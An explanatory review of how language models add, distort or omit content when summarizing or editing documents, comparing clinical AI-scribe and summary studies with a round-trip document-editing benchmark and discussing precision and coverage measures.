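# Additions and Omissions When Language Models Rewrite, Summarize or Reformat Documents

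## What it means to add, distort or omit

People often use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to turn a source document into another version of it. For example, a doctor may want a clinical note from the recording of a visit, or an accountant may want a ledger in a different file format. In these transformation tasks, the model can add things that have no basis in the source, distort its content, or omit things the reader needs.

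Researchers disagree about which failure is more common and which is worse. In his February 2026 blog post *Dont ignore omissions!*, Reiter cites medical evidence that most of the harmful mistakes are omissions, and complains that the field hardly studies them. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) describes models that damage the files they edit with sparse but severe errors that people are unlikely to notice. Reiter has mostly summaries in mind, while Laban and colleagues study edits that should lose nothing, so both could be right about their own kind of document.

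### Three errors in one hospital note

In an invented hospital note, Mrs Hall came in with pneumonia. She is allergic to penicillin, takes warfarin and had no chest pain. The ward gave her the antibiotic doxycycline, 100 mg twice a day. She needs another chest X-ray in six weeks.

Suppose a model summarizes it. An addition is content in the output that the source does not support, such as a statement that Mrs Hall smokes. A distortion is source content that the output includes but changes, such as a dose that becomes 200 mg or "no chest pain" that becomes "chest pain". An omission is content that the task required the output to keep but that is missing, such as the X-ray.

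This division is about the closest thing the field has to a consensus. Huidrom and Belz (2023), in *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, compared fifteen schemes for labelling errors in machine translations, summaries and similar output. They found almost complete agreement on the same three top-level classes, and much less on the subclasses. They distinguish the three by how an editor would fix the error, which means inserting something for an omission, removing something for an addition, and replacing something for a substitution (their word for distortion). They count the 200 mg dose as one substitution, rather than as a lost 100 and an invented 200, because the output does contain something meant to convey the dose. Some cases, such as a dropped "possibly", fit this test badly, and studies classify them differently.

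A statement can be true and still be an addition. Mrs Hall, for instance, may well smoke. Huidrom and Belz argue that when the input determines the content, only the source can justify a statement, whether or not it is true in the world. Some additions are useful. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that rewrite difficult sentences in easier language, and notes that inserted material can help when it explains jargon. For example, a version of the note for Mrs Hall's family might describe warfarin as a blood thinner, although the original does not.

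The usual word in the literature is "hallucination", but *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that the term has no agreed definition. Older surveys distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add information that nobody can verify from it. These correspond roughly to distortions and additions. A published hallucination rate may therefore cover additions alone or both additions and distortions. Huidrom and Belz avoid the word, partly because of its association with mental illness, and prefer "addition".

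### Splitting a text into claims

To count errors, checkers commonly break the text into atomic claims, because a sentence may be only half right. *CLATTER* (2025) defines an atomic claim as one that a checker can judge true or false against the document and that does not divide into smaller statements with truth values of their own. "Mrs Hall, who is allergic to penicillin, received doxycycline" becomes two claims. The checker then compares each claim with the source, which may support it, contradict it (as with the 200 mg dose) or be neutral (as with smoking).

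Splitting a text into claims is difficult. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) require that each claim follow from the text, that the claims together capture everything checkable in it, and that each claim make sense on its own. "She received 100 mg twice a day" fails the last requirement because it doesn't name the drug. They do not require claims to be as small as possible, because there is no clear point at which to stop splitting. For example, a sentence about California and New York implementing a plastic bag ban can sensibly be split into one claim per state, but nothing rules out further splits, down to "California exists". The number of claims in a text therefore depends partly on the person or system that splits it.

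*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) applied the whole procedure to summaries of hospital stays. A language model breaks the summary into claims, and for each claim the system retrieves up to fifty of the most relevant facts from the patient's record. The same model, given different instructions, then labels the claim Supported, Not Supported (the record contradicts the claim or backs only part of it) or Not Addressed. One summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock, but the record gave a procedure as the reason, so the model labeled the claim Not Supported. The same summary said the patient had been vomiting, which the retrieved facts didn't mention, so the model labeled that claim Not Addressed. The model also made mistakes when splitting summaries into claims. From a sentence listing several tests and several negative findings, it produced the claim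 that a heart ultrasound, which cannot examine the eyes, had shown no infection around them.

Chung and colleagues also had three clinicians label every claim. The clinicians agreed on 88.5% of claims from the model-written summaries. Agreement fell to 34.0% among claims that at least one clinician marked Not Supported, and to 31.1% among those that at least one marked Not Addressed. Some of that drop comes from how the claims were grouped, since most claims are plainly supported and a single stray label puts a claim in a low-agreement group. Still, figures that separate distortions from additions are probably less reliable than figures that combine them.

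### Tasks that keep everything and tasks that select

Whether a missing item is an error depends on the task. In translation and reformatting, it nearly always is. For translation, Lommel, Burchardt and colleagues (2014), in *Using a New Analytic Measure for the Annotation and Analysis*, define an omission as source content that is missing from the target, with no condition about importance.

Reversible edits are the clearest case for judging whether a model has added, distorted or omitted something. Laban and colleagues give a model a real accounting ledger and ask it to split the file by expense category. In a separate session, they ask it to merge the pieces back in date order. A perfect model returns the original ledger. Every entry matters, so nobody has to decide which ones to check. This round-trip test applies an edit and then its inverse, and compares the result with the original.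 If $s$ is the original document and $\hat{s}$ the reconstruction, a similarity score $\text{sim}(s,\hat{s})$ of 1 means that nothing of substance has changed. Because the scoring has to separate changes in content from changes in form, Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scorer for each of 52 professional fields. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, while changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

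A summary, by contrast, has to leave something out. Reiter argues that a text must contain the key content for its purpose, and that it shouldn't matter whether the unimportant content is there; including it may even make the text less useful. The permitted loss can be very large. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 hospital admissions with 2.9 million sentences of notes and had a language model compare each sentence with the clinicians' narrative summary of the stay. The model labelled 63.5% of the sentences as unrelated to the summary and only 5.9% as directly stated in it. Under the translators' definition, most of what a good summary does would count as error. Lin and colleagues therefore call something an omission only if it belonged in the summary and the summary does not cover it.

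Simplification falls between the two, since the writer tries to keep most but not all of the information. Notes on medical visits belong with summaries, because much of what people talk about in a consulting room has no place in a medical record.

Tests built for one kind of task can mislead on another. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a text-similarity measure trained to reward near-complete retention of facts. On 1,600 summaries of news articles, the correlation between source–summary similarity and experts' consistency ratings fell from a weak 0.21 before the training to 0.02 after it. This is probably because the trained measure gives faithful summaries lower scores for leaving out facts.

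In a selecting task, someone must first decide which facts are key, meaning facts in the source that a competent reader would insist on finding in the output. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, think people are best suited to list these facts because they know the priorities of their own field, but allow a model to draft the list where no human one exists. In *UniSumEval* (2024), several models propose key facts and human annotators confirm which ones are significant, correct and relevant. Lin and colleagues train a model on what clinicians chose to include in past summaries.

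Leaving the decision to a model's unaided judgment looks risky. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied notes of the kind written by AI scribes, which are products that record a medical visit and draft the clinical note. When two advanced models graded the importance of the same details, their agreement had a kappa of 0.177, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, kappa was 0.662, but the pair of models and the set of details were also different, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase.

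Taking the list from an existing human note also has a problem, because the note may not match what was said at the visit. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections against the visit transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

### Precision and coverage

Two fractions measure additions, distortions and omissions. Precision is the share of the output's claims that the source supports. Coverage, which many papers call recall or completeness, is the share of the source's key facts that appear in the output.

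$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{claims in the output that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the output}}$$

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{key facts that appear in the output}}{\text{all key facts in the source}}$$

Suppose a doctor reads Mrs Hall's note and declares all six of its facts key. The model's summary contains five claims.

| Key fact in the source | Claim in the summary | Result |
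|---|---|---|
| Came in with pneumonia | Came in with pneumonia | Supported |
| Allergic to penicillin | Allergic to penicillin | Supported |
| Takes warfarin | Takes warfarin | Supported |
| Doxycycline, 100 mg twice a day | Doxycycline, 100 mg twice a day | Supported |
| No chest pain | (nothing) | Omission |
| Chest X-ray in six weeks | (nothing) | Omission |
| (nothing) | Smokes | Addition |

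The source supports four of the five claims, so there is one addition and precision is 4/5, or 80%. Four of the six key facts appear, so there are two omissions and coverage is 4/6, or about 67%.

If the summary gives the dose as 200 mg, precision falls to 3/5 because the wrong dose is an unsupported claim, and coverage falls to 3/6 because the right dose is missing. A distortion therefore counts against a summary twice, even when an annotator records it as one error. A summary that says only "Mrs Hall came in with pneumonia" has a precision of 1/1 but a coverage of 1/6. Copying out the entire note makes both scores perfect, which is why Song and colleagues add a third measure, conciseness, for the share of summary sentences that correspond to some key fact. Precision also depends on how the summary is split into claims. If the correct dosage line of the summary in the table is divided into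 three claims (drug, amount, frequency), precision rises from 4/5 to 6/7 although the wording is unchanged.

The two numerators match in this example only because each supported claim covers one key fact. In real summaries, a supported claim can cover no key fact.

Published versions differ in detail. *TracSum* (2025), a benchmark for medical summaries, measures coverage by splitting a reference summary into claims and counting how many follow from the model's output. Song and colleagues score faithfulness, the property of saying only what the source supports, by sentence rather than by claim. In their example, one of three summary sentences is free of factual error and three of four key facts are present, so the summary is 33% faithful and 75% complete.

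### Where a checker has to start

In the table, each omission has a blank in the summary column, and the addition has a blank in the source column. A checker can find additions such as "Smokes" by looking up each of the summary's claims in the source. This procedure misses the X-ray because the summary doesn't mention it. For omissions, Lin and colleagues write, there is "no fixed set of claims to verify". The checker has to list the facts in the source, decide which of them matter, and look for each of those in the output. Chung and colleagues' system checks the claims in the output, and they state that it does not address omissions.

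Language models can miss omissions even when they have both texts to compare. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, gave models the original and shortened versions, and asked for the missing lines. They also ran the reverse test, inserting foreign lines at the same rate. Three models scored close to 99.5 out of 100 on the insertions, measured by F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms. On the deletions, the same three scored roughly 73, 33 and 30. Scores rose sharply when the researchers put a visible marker wherever a line had been deleted, which suggests that the models struggled because a deletion otherwise leaves nothing in the text to find. The models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

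Fox and colleagues found the same asymmetry in LLM judges, which are language models that score another model's output. They introduced single errors into clinical notes and measured how often a judge scored the note with the error below the original, where chance is 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the judge's instructions did not produce usable detection. Making the judge list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped, but only partly.

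*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) starts from the source less directly. It alters one fact in the source, for example changing "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds", and measures how far this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the wording of the unchanged summary. That probability should fall if the summary contains the fact and hardly change if it omits it. On 80 matched pairs of summaries, the method scored 0.76 to 0.83 at separating the two, where 0.5 is guessing, but a version that corrected for the effect of rewording scored only 0.59 to 0.62. The method does not choose which facts to test, so someone has to supply them.

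## The case that models mostly leave things out

If omissions are harder to check for than additions, researchers may also study them less. Reiter searched the 2025 papers of two leading language technology conferences for signs of this. At ACL, 96 papers mentioned "hallucination" and none mentioned "omission". At EMNLP, the counts were 64 and 1. In an early 2024 copy of the field's main paper archive, he found about five times as many papers on hallucination as on omission, so the imbalance seems to have grown.

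A keyword search misses papers that measure omissions under names such as coverage or recall. Still, Reiter's explanation for the imbalance is plausible. He thinks many researchers choose easy problems, and hallucinations are easier to detect than omissions. If he is right, the shortage of papers on omissions is not evidence that omissions are rare.

Reiter's main example comes from the work of his student Francesco Moramarco. A patient tells a doctor that he feels hot all the time, and leaving this out of the summary of the consultation could lead to a wrong diagnosis and the wrong care. He also lists reports of serious omissions in translation, weather forecasting, risk reporting and computer code. But he says medicine is the only field he knows of where researchers have claimed that omissions are a bigger problem than hallucinations, so the case depends mostly on medical studies.

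### Omissions in medical advice

Reiter relies most on a study by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), *First, do NOHARM*. They had language models give advice on 100 cases based on real requests from primary care doctors to specialists. A panel of physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test, by how far the benefits outweighed the harms. A model made an error of omission if it failed to recommend an action the panel considered appropriate, and an error of commission if it recommended one the panel considered inappropriate.

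Reiter quotes figures showing that 23% of cases had potentially serious harm and that 76% of those were omissions. Wu and colleagues have since revised the paper and now report potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and that omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

This is good evidence about medical advice, but the models weren't transforming a document. If a model fails to recommend a urine test, the test usually wasn't in the case description, so the model would have had to generate it. A summary that drops a penicillin allergy leaves out something that was in its source. A model could easily be bad at suggesting tests but still good at keeping the details of a document it summarizes.

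The scoring is also strict about omissions. Wu and colleagues say that their automatic grader often recorded an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have taken to be part of the question. The researchers also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing, and so can only make errors of omission. That adviser could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any of the models.

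### Summaries of patient records

Studies of actual summaries also find more omissions than additions, though the size of the gap varies widely. The most lopsided count comes from Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. Ten physicians in San Diego tried a tool inside their hospital's record system that used GPT-4 to summarize a patient's past notes. They commented in writing on 147 summaries, and two reviewers sorted the comments by theme. Missing information came up 46 times, and hallucinated or erroneous information five times.

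These figures count remarks that physicians chose to make. Nobody checked the summaries claim by claim, so an invented detail that looked plausible could have passed without comment. One typical complaint was that a summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes. At least one of the five comments about errors was about a distortion. A cardiology note described the narrowing of a heart valve as severe, and the summary called it moderate.

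In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 turn the doctor's notes from 100 emergency visits into discharge summaries. Two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with its note and found omissions in 47% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and inaccuracies in 10%. The inaccuracies were distortions, meaning that the note contained the correct information and the summary got it wrong. Between 42% and 52% of the summaries had a hallucination or an inaccuracy, depending on how many had both, so omissions may not have been more common than additions and distortions combined.

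Omissions slightly outnumber the other errors when each error is counted individually. In their comments on the GPT-4 summaries, the residents identified 64 omissions, 48 hallucinations and 10 inaccuracies. But 15 of the hallucinations arose because the hospital had blanked out identifying details before releasing the notes, sometimes removing medical content as well, and GPT-4 filled the gaps with guesses such as "headache". Ordinary notes would not have these gaps. Without those 15, the count is 64 omissions against 43 additions and distortions. Many of the remaining hallucinations were follow-up appointments or advice on when to return to hospital, and Williams and colleagues note that the invented instructions were often appropriate for the patient.

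The older GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern on the same 100 notes, with hallucinations in 64% of its summaries and omissions in 50%. GPT-4's hallucination rate was a third lower, but its omission rate was nearly the same.

A more recent study tested a system with more safeguards. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes a ten-week pilot in 2025. Every morning, François Grolleau and colleagues emailed eleven hospital physicians a summary of each patient's stay, drafted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They had used 88 of the 100 in their own paperwork, so the sample probably favours the better drafts.

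Outright invention was rare in this pilot, but omissions were only slightly more common than inaccuracies. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the paper's description of the omissions, in which physicians complained about missing plans for stable chronic conditions, summaries that did not fully convey a doctor's uncertainty about the diagnosis, and details that deserved more emphasis. Underemphasized details don't fit the usual definition of an omission, because they are in the summary.

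Lin and colleagues call omissions the more frequent failure, citing Kahl and colleagues and Williams and colleagues. Both of the cited studies found more omissions than additions, but by very different margins, 46 to 5 in one and 47% to 42% in the other.

### Notes from AI scribes

AI scribes work from a conversation rather than written notes. Most comparisons of commercial products use simulated visits so that every product can be tested on the same conversations. Arko, Hudelson and Kumar tested four products on two simulated visits and checked the notes against the transcripts. Omissions made up 71% of the errors, additions 19.4% and incorrect facts 6.5%. With only two visits, one unusual conversation could change these figures substantially.

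In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), researchers and medical residents read out scripts based on eleven real visits while one of two products listened. The residents then looked for errors in the 44 draft notes. The two products made almost the same number of errors per note, 3.0 and 2.8. But omissions were 83% of the errors for one product and 54% for the other, which more often included material that was correct but irrelevant or in the wrong place. The share of omissions seems to depend a lot on how a vendor sets up its product.

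In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) report the highest share of omissions, 83.8% of all errors. They played eight acted consultations to seven products and counted as an omission any clinical detail that came up in the conversation but was missing from the note. This standard is demanding, because a good doctor's note would leave out some of those details too.

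*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) is the only one of these studies that did not use simulations. In it, 31 physicians in California used a scribe in their ordinary clinics and rated 356 of its drafts. They reported omissions in 64 notes, hallucinations in 41 and "accidental inclusions" in 33. An accidental inclusion was something from the visit that the note got wrong, such as recording a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, so most of these are distortions. Omissions were the largest category, but hallucinations and accidental inclusions together accounted for 74 reports.

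The physicians in this survey had no transcript and typically reviewed a note about four hours after the visit. Biro and colleagues argue that this makes omissions especially hard to catch, because the physician has to remember what was said. The survey may therefore have missed more omissions than additions.

An overall error rate doesn't show which kind of error was most common. For example, *Ambient AI in Medicine*, a blog post from the medical record software company Praxis EMR, cites a 2025 comparison of five scribes on 14 simulated visits with an overall error rate of 26.3%.

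The table puts the clinical counts side by side, with each study's categories matched as closely as possible to additions and distortions.

| Study | Unit of count | Omissions | Additions | Distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahl and colleagues | Physicians' comments | 46 | 5, including distortions | (counted with additions) |
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-4 | Errors | 64 | 48 | 10 |
| Stanford University | Summaries with the error, of 100 | 25 | 2 | 20 |
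| Arko and colleagues | Share of errors | 71% | 19.4% | 6.5% |
| Biro and colleagues, product A | Errors | 55 | 3 | 4 |
| Biro and colleagues, product B | Errors | 33 | 7 | 6 |
| Draper and colleagues | Share of errors | 83.8% | 7.8% | 8.3% |
| *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* | Notes with the error, of 356 | 64 | 41 | 33 |

Omissions outnumber additions in every row. Against additions and distortions together, they range from about nine to one in front to slightly behind.

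### When the errors are weighted by severity

Even if most omissions are trivial, they can still account for most severe errors. Draper and colleagues had four doctors rate the severity of each error from 1 to 5. Only 5.3% of omissions scored 4 or more, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations and 17.6% of factual inaccuracies. Omissions still made up 60% of the severe errors because there were so many of them. At these rates, 1,000 errors would include about 838 omissions, 44 of them severe, and about 161 other errors, about 29 of them severe.

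This is the best reply that holders of the omission view can make, but it works only if omissions are very numerous. At the same severity rates, omissions would have to make up more than about 77% of all errors to account for most of the severe ones. They exceed that share for Draper and colleagues' scribes and for one of Biro and colleagues' two products, but not for Biro and colleagues' other product or for Arko and colleagues' four products combined.

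Other severity ratings are mixed. In the California survey, physicians gave one of the two highest harm ratings to omissions in 7 notes, to hallucinations in 9 and to accidental inclusions in 5. Williams and colleagues had a senior emergency physician score the potential harm of GPT-4's errors from 0 to 7. Omissions averaged 0.67, hallucinations 0.42 and inaccuracies 0.70.

### Extracting evidence from cancer papers

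Outside the clinic, one of the clearest results for the omission view comes from *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026). The task was to fill in a long questionnaire about each of 24 research papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice causes breast cancer in people. Three experts and four models answered the specialist questions on each paper. For 75 free-text answers, the researchers compared each model's version with the three experts' answers combined.

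Every model had between 64 and 68 omissions. The two larger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no hallucinations or distortions. Of the two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash had two and GPT-5 Nano had seven, including a misread table of results.

The larger models avoided the additions and distortions but left out as much as the smaller ones. Williams and colleagues found something similar when they compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are only two comparisons, and the second uses models from 2023. But if the pattern is general, omissions will make up a growing share of errors as models improve, which may be the strongest argument for taking omissions more seriously now.

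The raw number of omissions makes them seem more serious than they were. The models were judged against the pooled knowledge of three experts, who tended to make different points and included some that were irrelevant to the question. The researchers considered most of the omissions minor, although the models repeatedly failed to comment on whether a study's sample was large enough. In 51 to 62 of the answers, the models also made points that the paper supported but none of the three experts had mentioned.

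### What people leave out

A single expert would probably have done no better against that pooled standard. The models' answers overlapped with an individual expert's about as much as two experts' answers did with each other. Most of the studies of summaries and scribes have no human comparison, so they can't show whether models leave out more than the people who would otherwise do the writing.

In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary care records, some written by a model and some by other clinicians. They identified 11 inaccuracies or hallucinations in the model's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. The model's summary was rated higher in 25 of 70 cases, where raters liked, among other things, that it did not omit important information. One of the clinicians' summaries had a significant omission. These remarks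 come only from the cases where the model's summary was rated higher, so they don't show whether models or clinicians omit more overall. Blinded comparisons, such as *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, are better suited to that question.

Wu and colleagues also ran a trial in which 101 physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases, with GPT-5.4 provided for two of them. The physicians often left out appropriate recommendations from the model. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's own answers. Language models give many incomplete answers, but evidently people give them too.

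### Why models would omit more than they add

The simplest explanation is compression. Suppose a visit produces 100 clinical details and the note has room for 30. If 5% of the 70 details left out belonged in the note, it has three or four omissions. If 5% of the 30 details included are wrong, it has one or two additions or distortions. Omissions would be more common even though the error rate is the same for both groups.

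Some evidence supports this. In Arko and colleagues' comparison, the product with the shortest notes had the highest rate of omissions, and the one with the longest notes the highest rate of additions. Draper and colleagues found that each scribe wrote notes of about the same length whatever the visit. An eleven-minute consultation about diarrhoea got roughly as many words as a five-minute one about headaches, so the scribes had to leave out more of the longer conversation.

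But length doesn't fully explain omissions. Draper and colleagues found no significant relationship between the length of a note and its number of errors. In the emergency department study, GPT-4's summaries had a median of 235 words, about a third shorter than GPT-3.5's, yet slightly fewer of them had omissions. Omissions seem to depend at least as much on how a model selects content as on the length of its output.

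A second explanation is that the model never received the missing content. The tool that Kahl and colleagues tested could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) for the notes and the summary combined. Twenty-seven comments were about technical limits of this kind, and one physician complained that only two notes had fitted. This should be much less of a problem today, since Kahl and colleagues mention a newer model that accepts 400,000 tokens. The limit also doesn't explain the missing kidney transplant assessment, which was in a note that the model did receive. Williams and colleagues excluded notes that were too long for their models and still found many omissions.

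Even when a document fits within a model's input limit, the model may not use all of it well. The researchers in the cancer study had found 13 contradictions within the papers, such as numbers that did not match. No model detected more than one of them when given a whole paper, but three models detected 9, 11 and 12 when given only the relevant sections. Finding contradictions is a different task from summarizing, but the result suggests that a large input limit doesn't ensure that a model will use every part of the input.

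Scribes have a different input problem because a microphone can't pick up what nobody says aloud. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that also receives video while a pharmacist takes a patient's medication history. The scribe made 46 errors in 2,160 pieces of information, and 36 of them were errors of commission, such as a wrong name or tablet strength. Omissions were no longer the main problem with more of the input available and set fields to fill in, which left the model little to decide about what belonged in the record.

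The third explanation is that the model lacks information about what the reader needs. The San Diego tool used one fixed set of instructions for every department, although emergency doctors and primary care doctors look for different things in a patient's history. Kahl and colleagues think this probably contributed to the omissions. Lin and colleagues cite research in which models' judgments of clinical relevance often differed from physicians'. In Draper and colleagues' study, the scribes tended to drop worries about work or dementia, normal findings, and symptoms that patients described. These details could reasonably be mistaken for small talk or clutter.

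Uncertainty seems to make this harder. The scribes that Draper and colleagues tested made a median of zero errors on the headache consultation, where the doctor gave a clear diagnosis and plan, and five on a rash whose cause was still unclear. The Stanford physicians' complaint that diagnostic uncertainty was missing fits with this. A stated conclusion is an obvious thing to record, but when the doctor is weighing up possibilities, the model has to work out which of them a later reader will want.

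If the model's main problem is lacking information about what the reader expects, better instructions should help, and some evidence suggests they do. Wu and colleagues gave models an example that encouraged complete answers, and the general-purpose models improved. Specialized medical tools got worse, probably because their developers had already given them instructions suited to the task. Some omissions may therefore be a reasonable response to a vague request.

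### What could tilt these results towards omissions

Several of these systems had safeguards against additions. Williams and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4 ended with "Do not include any additional information not present in the note," but did not warn against leaving out anything important. According to TechTarget, the Stanford system cross-checked its drafts and added citations to reduce hallucinations, which is partly why there were only two in 100 summaries. The finding is therefore about systems designed to avoid additions, and a model without those safeguards might have a different balance of additions and omissions. A defender of the omission view can fairly reply that real products have such safeguards too, so omissions are what users will actually see.

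Reviewers also judge the two errors by different standards. They have to find that the source doesn't support something to call it an addition, but a reviewer in the California survey could call something an omission just because they would have included it. Williams and colleagues found that residents initially agreed on omissions 91.9% of the time, a little less than on hallucinations or inaccuracies, and they attribute this to differences in what clinicians prefer to include. When reviewers count every departure from their own preferences as an error, the number of omissions can rise without the summaries getting worse.

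The models are also old. Kahl and colleagues and Williams and colleagues used versions of GPT-4 from 2023, and Draper and colleagues collected their scribes' notes between August 2024 and January 2025. The newest models in the cancer study date from 2025. Later models may omit less because they can process more text, or the pattern from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 may have continued, with fewer errors overall but an even larger share of them omissions.

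Probably most important, these studies all asked for a summary, a medical note or a set of extracted findings. The model therefore had to leave out most of its source and could easily leave out too much. None of the studies asked a model to return a document with all its content, as Laban and colleagues did with their accounting ledger.

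## The case that models mostly add or distort

A model that must return everything in a document doesn't have to judge what matters, which removes one major cause of omissions. The remaining errors should then be mostly wrong content, and Laban and colleagues found roughly this in the best models they tested. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, is the main evidence for the view that additions and distortions are the bigger problem.

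### Twenty edits to one document

DELEGATE-52 chains ten round trips, such as splitting a ledger and merging it again, so each model makes twenty edits to the same document. The documents are 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long and cover 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The test cycles through different edits and also gives the model files it doesn't need.

In a test of 19 models, the frontier models Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had damaged an average of about 25% of the content by the end, and the other models did worse.

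In a single run, a model typically returns the document almost intact several times and then loses 10 to 30 points or more, out of 100, in one round trip. Drops of at least 10 points account for more than 80% of the total damage, though about 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had no drop that large. Averages make the damage look gradual. GPT 5.4, for example, averaged 94.3 after one round trip, 79.4 after five and 71.5 after ten.

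The amount of damage also depends heavily on the test conditions. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. In another comparison, it scored 66.9 when the edits varied and 87.1 when it repeated one edit and its inverse ten times. Edits that reorganize a whole document, such as splitting and merging files, were harder than local changes to the text. Giving GPT 5.4 tools to run code and write files lowered its final score from 71.5 to 68.3. Someone who asks for a single edit to a short file will probably see much less than 25% damage.

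### Separating missing content from wrong content

A low score doesn't show whether content disappeared or came back wrong. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues counted the elements of each document before and after a round trip, such as the entries in a ledger or the ingredients in a recipe. They did this for the 38 fields in which such a count makes sense. If $n_{\text{original}}$ is the number of elements at the start, $n_{\text{returned}}$ the number at the end and $s$ the similarity score from 0 to 1, then

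$$\text{coverage}=\min\left(\frac{n_{\text{returned}}}{n_{\text{original}}},\,1\right)$$

$$\text{deletion}=1-\text{coverage}\qquad\text{corruption}=\text{coverage}-s$$

Suppose a ledger has 100 entries, the model returns 90, and the score is 0.70. Coverage is 90/100, or 0.90, so deletion is 0.10 and corruption is 0.90 − 0.70, or 0.20. Together they make up the total loss of 0.30, a third of which is deletion.

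Deletion accounted for 70 to 73% of the loss for weak models such as GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22 to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Laban and colleagues conclude that current models damage documents mainly by changing content incorrectly rather than by deleting it.

These percentages are shares of very different totals. GPT 4o finished with a score of 14.7, so it lost about 85 points. At the reported shares, roughly 60 of those points were deletion and 25 were corruption. A frontier model that lost 25 points would have lost about 6 to deletion and 19 to corruption. Deletion therefore fell by about nine tenths between the weak model and the strong one, and corruption by only about a quarter. (This is a rough calculation, because the totals come from all 52 fields and the shares from 38.)

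The comparison is a little unfair to the stronger model, because GPT 4o returned only about 40% of the elements and so had less content to get wrong. More than half of what GPT 4o returned was wrong, compared with about a fifth for the frontier model. Better models also distort less, but they have improved faster at keeping content. This is the opposite of the trend in the clinical and cancer studies, where the stronger models invented less but left out about as much as the weaker ones.

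### What a count of entries can't show

This method can misclassify omissions as corruption because it compares only the number of elements. Suppose for simplicity that the score is the share of original entries that come back intact. Each ledger in this table would then score 0.70.

| What the model did to 100 entries | Entries returned | Deletion | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped 10 and altered 20 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
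| Dropped 30 and invented 20 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Dropped 30 and duplicated 30 others | 100 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Kept all 100 but dropped the payee's name from 30 | 100 | 0 | 0.30 |

A model that drops 30 entries and invents 20 gets the same figures as one that drops 10 and alters 20. If a model fills every gap with a duplicate, the method detects no deletions. The only errors in the last row are names missing from entries. These are omissions, but the method counts them all as corruption.

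Missing details within an entry could make the true share of omissions noticeably higher than 22 to 27%. They seem a more realistic problem than a model dropping 30 entries and inventing 20 to replace them, which probably doesn't happen often.

In a second analysis, which doesn't depend on counting elements, Laban and colleagues gave each failure they examined one of eleven labels and treated two of them, content loss and truncation, as deletion. Deletion made up 35% of labelled failures overall, ranging from 28% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 43% for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Chat. It was a minority for every model, even GPT 4o, for which deletion explained most of the damage by the first method. The results for GPT 4o probably differ because its deletions were fewer but larger. A document that breaks off halfway loses half its entries in a single failure.

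"Corruption" also covers more than additions and distortions. The other nine labels include hallucination and mathematical errors, but also reordering, duplicated content, syntax errors, changes of structure and edits that the model never reversed. A ledger whose entries are out of order, or still split into separate files, may contain no false statements. So most of the damage done by the best models comes from content that is present but wrong in some way, and an unknown part of that content is invented or false.

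The round trip can't distinguish errors made in the edit from errors made in its reversal. A model can also get a high score by doing less than it was told, because a half-finished edit is easier to undo. When Laban and colleagues had an LLM judge check 12,409 edits, it classified 16.7% as only partly carried out. The scores may therefore be slightly too high.

DELEGATE-52 tests only edits that can be reversed. Nobody can reconstruct a hospital record from its summary, so the test doesn't cover the summarization tasks in which clinicians found so many omissions.

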